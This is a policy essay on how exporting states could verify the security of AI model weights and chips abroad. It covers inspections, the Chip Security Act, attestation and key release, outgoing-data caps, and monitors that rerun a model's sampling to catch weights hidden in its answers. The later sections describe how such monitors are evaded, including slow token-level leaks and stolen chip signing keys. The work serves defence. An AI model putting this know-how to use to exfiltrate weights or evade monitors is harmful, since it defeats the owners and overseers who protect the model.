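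A clean result should make an official more confident, but not certain. Suppose the official thought, before the audit, that the site was equally likely to have ten failing controls or none. If a random check of 30 controls finds nothing wrong, the chance that ten are failing drops from 50 percent to about 16 percent.

Someone could have stolen the weights even from an operator with a perfect score. An employee with permission to read the file could have copied it while every control worked as designed, or an intruder could have used a flaw that the list of controls doesn't cover. The theft could also have happened before the operator introduced the controls. An inspector would have to search old network and access records for traces, which a skilled thief would have tried to erase.

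### Checks on exported chips

BIS already makes checks abroad, called end-use checks, which mainly concern goods and buyers. A BIS officer posted at an embassy, another embassy official or an agent sent from the United States visits the foreign company. Before BIS decides on a licence, the visitor checks whether the buyer is genuine and could plausibly use the goods. After delivery, the visitor asks to see the goods, compares them with the shipping records and asks who uses them. The visitor reports to BIS, which can refuse later licences or put the company on a list of companies with which exporters should take extra care.

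In the early 2020s, BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of these checks a year, across all types of controlled goods. It had about a dozen officers posted abroad, and for several years a single officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. Visits also depend on the host government. In China, the commerce ministry arranges them and its officials attend.

Chip sales can quickly outgrow that capacity. From December 2025 through May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a House committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Reuters reported in November that a blacklisted Chinese university with close military ties had bought Nvidia H200s in October. On December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had ended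 up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

Counting chips is manageable once an inspector is inside the building. If a site should have 1,000 servers and 10 are gone, an inspector who asks to see 260 chosen at random and checks their serial numbers has about a 95 percent chance of finding that some are missing. At two minutes a server, the check takes nearly nine hours. But it would not show how well the site protects its weights, and BIS has had no published standard for judging that since it withdrew the January 2025 annex.

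US companies that receive advanced chips without a licence in the five countries that the November 2026 rule added must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is also self-certification, and BIS learns little from it unless someone checks the reports against the chips in the racks.

### The Chip Security Act and short notice

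The Chip Security Act would add to these checks. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could check whether anyone had diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the mechanism could be "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises, or a technical method such as estimating a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal. Commerce would choose the mechanism, so the bill could become law without leading to any inspections.

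Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random and that a company with enough warning can move incriminating items off site. The blog post argues for random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice before checking a site for undeclared nuclear activity. If they are already at a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice.

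Surprise inspections matter even more for weights than for chips. Removing a thousand servers takes time and leaves gaps in the racks, but an operator could delete an extra copy of a model, close unauthorized accounts and call in more guards in an afternoon. Two weeks' notice would not change thick walls or shielded rooms, so an exporting state could announce building inspections well ahead and reserve surprise visits for staff, accounts and copies. Inspectors could also ask for records from the weeks before they gave notice.

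More frequent visits also raise the chance of detection. If a site keeps a forbidden copy of a model for 30 days of the year, two visits on random days have about a 16 percent chance of falling within that period, and twelve have about a 64 percent chance. In the earlier example, a similar increase in the detection rate, from 20 to 60 percent, cut the penalty needed to deter cheating by two-thirds. Inspectors can arrive at short notice only if they already have visas, so the Additional Protocol obliges states to issue visas for repeated visits. A chip licence binds only companies, so BIS would need the host government to agree to do the same.

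By early December 2026, Congress had not decided on the bill. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill includes it, and the administration has commented on the chip measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

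*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's description of the proposed mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That criticism fits tracking technology better than inspection visits, which officials have made for decades. The article also says that strict controls on American satellites from 1998 encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. American inspections might likewise lead buyers to avoid American products, particularly if the visits were frequent and one-sided.

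Even if the bill passes, its audits would check whether chips have gone to a barred destination. Commerce could send the same people to check weight security, but would need a separate legal basis, such as a licence condition.

### When the inspector is also a threat

A thorough security report would help a thief, because it would describe the network, name the suppliers, give the guards' response times and list the unrepaired weaknesses. An agency that collected such reports from every site would have a guide to breaking into all of them, and foreign spies would try to steal it.

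The exporting state may also want the weights. This conflict of interest is limited at Site A, because the model belongs to a US laboratory and the US government wants it kept safe. The operator may still worry about what inspectors learn about its other customers. At Sites B and C, American officials would be examining the defences of another country's national laboratory. US spy agencies carry out cyber operations, so the laboratory would have reason to wonder who else would read the report. Any government asked to admit inspectors can cite American newspaper reports from 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

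The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service is a gentler model. Since the mid-1990s, it has sent teams to review how countries guard nuclear material against theft and sabotage, but only when a state asks for one. Specialists from several other countries study the state's laws and regulations, interview officials and usually visit a nuclear site. They compare what they find with an international convention and IAEA guidance. Their confidential report gives the host government recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice, and that government decides whether to publish any of it. Some governments invite a second team a few years later to see what has changed.

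Hosts can be frank with such a team because it can't punish them. But the missions are poor evidence of compliance, since states with something to hide need not invite one. A chip licence could require the national laboratory to invite such a review and confirm that it had acted on the recommendations, without giving the US government the report. The government would then be relying largely on trust, so it might want a separate compliance check. Different people should do the two jobs, because staff will stop admitting problems to an adviser who can hold up a chip shipment.

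Neutral auditors are the most obvious way to keep the inspecting state at a distance. The two governments could agree on a list of firms or individual experts, and each could remove people it distrusts, just as states can already refuse particular IAEA inspectors. Neutral people would be harder to find for AI than for nuclear inspections, since many of the specialists work for American companies or have worked for a government. An auditor who knows the weak points of many sites is also a target for bribery and hacking, so auditors would need strong security and should keep as few records as possible.

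**Pass/fail reports** limit the information that leaves the site. The auditor would give the full findings to the laboratory and tell Washington only whether the site met the standard on a given date. But Washington could not see whether the auditor had been lenient. At some sites, a second auditor chosen at random could repeat the check and report only whether the two results agreed. A "fail" can still help an attacker by identifying a site worth attacking, so the laboratory should have time to make repairs before anyone else receives the result, unless the auditor finds signs of a theft.

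**Inspection in the recipient's presence** lets the laboratory watch the inspectors. Its staff would escort them, cover screens that show unrelated research and read their notes before they left. The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows a similar arrangement, called managed access, so that a state can protect commercial secrets and sensitive nuclear information during a visit. But an escort can also steer inspectors away from security problems. The inspectors should therefore choose which rooms and records to check, at random where possible, while the laboratory controls what they take away. If they need an instrument, they could bring two identical ones and let the laboratory pick one to take apart while they use the other.

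A test attack run by the inspecting state would still be unacceptable at Sites B and C under any of these arrangements. The national laboratory would be letting a foreign government practise breaking in, and the testers could remember a flaw without reporting it. The laboratory should instead hire the testers from a list that both governments accept, and keep their report of how they got in. A neutral auditor could watch the test and confirm to Washington that it was a serious attempt and that the laboratory had fixed the flaws the testers exploited.

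## Checking by technical evidence

Auditors, inspectors and test teams can enter a foreign data center only with the host's consent, and they see it only on the days they visit. Machines can produce some of the same evidence every day and send it abroad. The most developed methods are signed statements about the software a chip is running and measurements of the data that leaves the site.

### Attestation and key release

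An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its hardware and software, which a remote party can check. It protects weights only if somebody refuses to hand over the decryption key without it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence. At the hypothetical Site A, it would run as follows:

1. The US laboratory encrypts its weights and sends the file to the site. It also builds and signs the software that will run the model, and lists the conditions for releasing the key.
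2. The operator switches the chips to their protected mode and starts the laboratory's software in a confidential virtual machine, a compartment whose memory the operator's own programs cannot read.
3. A remote verifier sends the compartment a random number that it has never used before.
4. The main processor and the AI chip each sign a statement containing that number, their security settings and a fingerprint of the software. The fingerprint is a short number computed from every byte of the program, so changing one byte changes the fingerprint.
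5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the statements with the laboratory's conditions. It rejects old statements, unexpected software and disabled security features.
6. A key service sends the key to the compartment over an encrypted channel.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering customers.

Suppose a technician at Site A alters the software so that it also writes the weights to a disk. The fingerprint changes, so the altered version never receives the key. The technician can't reuse a statement from before the alteration because it contains the wrong random number.

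The verifier trusts a chip's signature because the manufacturer vouches for the chip. A recipient government that relied on the same evidence would have to trust the manufacturers too, and the main ones are American.

Researchers have already used this technology with a commercial closed model. A team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a confidential virtual machine with one H100 chip, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The team wanted to let outside evaluators test a model without showing its owner their questions or receiving its weights. But the machine was in Google's own cloud, so the company with physical access to the chip also owned the model. At Site A, those would be different companies.

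### Who should hold the keys

In NVIDIA's sequence, the model's owner loads the keys into a key service on the premises. That keeps the model available if the outside connection fails, but at Site A it would put the key and the encrypted weights in the same operator's building. A key service that the US laboratory runs in the United States serves an exporter better.

The laboratory would then have a record of each time the model started, including the chip and software used. It could refuse to unlock more copies than the licence allows, and could show the record to BIS as evidence of compliance. BIS would not need to hold the key. If a government held the key, it could shut down a foreign service over an unrelated dispute, and customers would know that.

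The operator may object that the laboratory could do the same. A better arrangement than splitting the key in half would be for the laboratory, the operator and a neutral body to each hold a share, with any two able to release the key. This would prevent the laboratory from stopping the service alone and the operator from unlocking the weights alone, whereas a key split in half would let either of them block the model. The laboratory would accept the risk that the operator and the neutral body might act together against it.

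Attestation is less practical at Sites B and C, because researchers change their training software constantly and someone would have to approve each new fingerprint. Attesting only the machines that control traffic leaving the network would be easier, since their software rarely needs to change.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest is a proposed standard format for such arrangements. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released it in September 2026 as a developer preview. It is meant for customers who want to run a valuable model on infrastructure they control, including government-backed clouds that keep everything within one country. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer".

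The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software fingerprints and the hardware evidence a machine must supply. Siddique explained the process in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and a custodian both sign the policy, and the custodian runs the key service. An exporting state would care most about who the custodian is, because if the operator of Site A had that role, it would be checking itself.

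Permission to use the weights also expires. The software must renew it at set intervals or stop serving customers and wipe its copy of the key. With a six-hour interval, a laboratory that stopped renewing at noon would expect the service to end by six o'clock. But a seven-hour network failure would also cut off every customer. A longer interval would make the service more reliable but give a dishonest operator more time.

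The public demonstration tests only the rule for releasing a key. It uses invented statements in place of real chip signatures and a placeholder in place of a real key. A request with the approved fingerprint received the key, and a request with a different fingerprint did not. The accompanying 91 tests also use invented certificates and skip the check on the AI chip's signature. By its own account, OPAQUE has run the full exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds.

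Siddique acknowledges that an approved fingerprint identifies software but does not show that it is safe. If the laboratory approves a program that can export the weights, the program will pass every check and receive the key, so someone still has to read the code.

### Measuring what leaves the site

Records of decryption-key use show where someone unlocked the weights, but not whether the weights then left over the network. Measuring outgoing data helps detect such a transfer because the weights are much larger than a model's normal output. A 500-word answer is less than 3 kilobytes, so a 2.8-terabyte model is about the size of a billion such answers.

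The US laboratory could compare the reading from a meter on Site A's outgoing cable with the number of tokens it billed. If customers' answers account for 30 gigabytes a day and the meter records 900, something else accounts for the other 870. At that rate, a thief would need just over three days to copy the model.

A meter can reveal a theft in progress, while a cap on outgoing data slows the theft from the start. The cap loses the operator business, because one based on average demand turns customers away at busy times and one designed for text leaves little room for other services. A voice call at 24 kilobits a second uses as much bandwidth as 15 people receiving text at 50 tokens a second.

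Compressing the answers would allow a tighter cap for the same number of customers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) studied ways to do this with a small model that both sender and receiver can run. The small model predicts the next token, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct its guesses. Earlier researchers had reduced ordinary text to about a tenth of its size this way. The 2026 team roughly doubled the compression by adapting the small model to the subject. When they had a model shorten the answer before compressing it, the result was about 3 percent of the original size.

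If their traffic were compressed to a tenth of its size, the 600 people who could use a 1-megabit-per-second link would need only a tenth of its capacity. Lowering the cap to match would lengthen the time needed to copy the 2.8-terabyte model from 259 days to about seven years. But thieves can also compress the weights. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model's weights sixteenfold with little loss of quality after some extra training. The same compression would cut the seven years to about five months. An exporting state should therefore base a cap on the compressed size of the weights, and review it as compression improves.

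The same researchers tested hidden marks in the weights, which could help an owner trace a stolen copy, and found that they required few resources and were reasonably robust. A laboratory with ten foreign hosts could mark each host's copy differently. If a stolen copy surfaced, the mark would show which host had lost it. But if an intelligence service kept the copy to itself, the laboratory would have nothing to examine.

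Limits on data flow can also restrict how a recipient uses its chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could run models for customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could verify the wiring without seeing any code. At Site A this would be a conduct condition. At Sites B and C it would defeat the purpose of the national laboratory's purchase.

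### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder could stay within the expected traffic by hiding the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Several next words are usually plausible at each point in an answer, and software under the intruder's control could choose among them in a pattern that encodes the weights for an accomplice posing as a customer.

The laboratory can look for this by repeating the model's random draws. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible token and draws one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Someone who repeats the draw with the same weights, question and seed will nearly always get the same token. A different token may mean someone has interfered.

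Some differences are innocent, because rounding varies slightly with the order in which chips add numbers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated that about 2 percent of tokens could change for this reason. In their design, a server records each question, answer and seed. An isolated second server reruns a random sample with a trusted copy of the model and scores how likely each token is to be legitimate.

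Tests of the method used open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, 500 prompts, and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the method limited the information an intruder could hide to under 0.5 percent, while flagging fewer than 1 percent of honest tokens. That slows a theft more than 200-fold. In one example, a service with a 1-terabyte model sends out roughly 1 terabyte a day, so stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the model sixteenfold would cut the 200 days to less than two weeks.

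Checking an answer takes less hardware time than generating it, because the second server already has the whole answer and can process it in one pass. This typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently. The second server also needs to check only a small share of the answers. If a service sends a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages and 1 percent of the messages hide data, a random sample of one message in 5,000 will contain about 1,000 of them.

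The harder problem is deciding when to raise an alarm. Each answer gives only weak evidence, and a monitor that runs for years will eventually see a series of honest answers that look suspicious by chance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this with a running score that starts at 1. Suppose one honest answer in ten looks suspicious. In a simplified version of the method, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.5. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average.

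If an intruder makes half the answers look suspicious, the score typically grows by about two-thirds per answer and passes the alarm threshold of 200 after about 11 answers. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. The researchers allow another 1 in 200 chance of error in measuring what honest answers look like, which brings the total false-alarm risk to 1 percent.

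The researchers tested four open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights, in 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers each. When the intruder did not know the seed, the method caught every attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. When the researchers set the 2025 method to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, it missed all of these attacks and flagged every honest stream. Its designers had deliberately left the alarm rule to each operator.

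An intruder who knows the seed can change only tokens that were nearly tied with an alternative, where honest errors also occur. Against such an intruder, the method always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token on one model, typically after 85 answers, but on another it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within the 250 answers.

At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 750 trillion tokens to copy the 2.8-terabyte model. A service sending 50 tokens a second to 100,000 people around the clock would take nearly five years to produce that many. A 256-bit decryption key, however, would fit in fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 13 pages of text. A thief with the key could read an encrypted copy that someone had carried out on a disk, so the disks need guarding even when they are encrypted.

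Both studies report early results on models far smaller than the most capable ones. They are not independent of each other, because Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both. The false-alarm guarantee also depends on customers' questions and the server's software staying much the same, so the laboratory would have to measure honest behaviour again after a major update.

The 2025 design also assumes the intruder has no physical access and no other way to send data out, and that nobody can alter the records. But the operator of Site A has physical access and owns the machines that keep the records. The US laboratory could regenerate the answers at home, but customers' questions would then cross the border, which some host governments want to prevent. It could put the second server at the site instead, but that server would need its own copy of the weights.

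### Physical access

Attestation depends on secrets inside the chips, which the recipient has in its building at all times. Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat the protection in confidential-computing chips. Attackers who extract a chip's signing key can produce statements that look genuine. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature does not show whether the signing key has been stolen. The laboratory might then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

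A key service can limit the damage by accepting only chips on a list, checking whether the same chip seems to be in two places, and removing any that behave oddly. Locked cabinets, cameras and unannounced visits make physical tampering harder. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections can often make up for immature technology. An exporting state should treat attestation at Site A as good evidence when the operator may be careless or mildly dishonest, but as weak evidence if the host's intelligence service has access to the server hall.

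A chip's signature also gives no evidence about guards, doors or the people who hold passwords. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls for that level and expects that an organization can introduce them within six to twelve months. Attestation can help check the controls that concern the state of a machine, but an exporting state still needs records, interviews and visits to check controls on staff or buildings.

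### Tamper-resistant hardware for weights

Better hardware could narrow the gap, such as the secure weight module, a proposed device for running a model without exposing its weights. *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and civil society, ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities and confidential computing fourth. Neither was among the six projects that participants considered most cost-effective. Because the module is still a proposal, no exporting state could sensibly make it a licence condition now.

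The devices that banks use to protect encryption keys are a limited guide to protecting model weights. These devices do small calculations with keys that are a few hundred or a few thousand bits long. A weight module would have to hold terabytes and either run the entire model inside the protected area or send weights out to chips that might leak them. For a 2.8-terabyte model, running it inside would mean protecting about 35 H100s, along with their cooling and the connections between them.

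Scher and Thiergart describe a related idea, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks how the chip is used. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024, they thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, wrongly destroying 35 chips after false alarms would cost more than $1 million. Erasing the keys would be a milder response but would still interrupt the service.

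A sealed device would also be politically awkward at Sites B and C. The national laboratory would have to install a foreign-made box that it could not open, next to its most valuable research. Letting its engineers take apart a few randomly chosen units before installation would help, but it would also teach them how the protection works.

### Which duties an outsider can check

The table sorts the main duties by the best evidence an exporting state could get today. It assumes the US laboratory runs the key service for Site A. At Sites B and C, the national laboratory would have to agree to produce the remote evidence.

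| Duty | Best way to check it now | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release the key only to approved software on approved chips | Remotely, from attestation and key records | Someone extracts a chip's signing key, or the approved software has a flaw |
| Keep the stored weights encrypted | Remotely for the file that the laboratory sent | Someone makes a decrypted copy while the model runs |
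| Stop using the model when permission expires | Remotely, because the laboratory can refuse to renew | The software fails to wipe the key |
| Cap outgoing data | Remotely from a meter, after a visit to check the cables | The operator adds a second cable later |
| Send no hidden data in answers | Partly, by repeating a sample of them | Very slow leaks and small secrets get through |
| Keep guards, locked doors and shielded rooms | By visit | Standards slip between visits |
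| Vet staff and limit who enters | By visit, from records and interviews | A vetted employee takes a bribe |
| Buy equipment only from approved suppliers | By visit, from purchase records and a sample of parts | A supplier has hidden a device that nobody finds |
| Keep no unauthorized copy of the weights | No conclusive check; visits can find some copies | A copy on a single drive is in another building |
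| Report every theft | No conclusive check; old records may contain traces | The recipient hides the theft or never notices it |
| Resist pressure from the host government | No way to show it in advance | Officials order the staff to cooperate and keep quiet |
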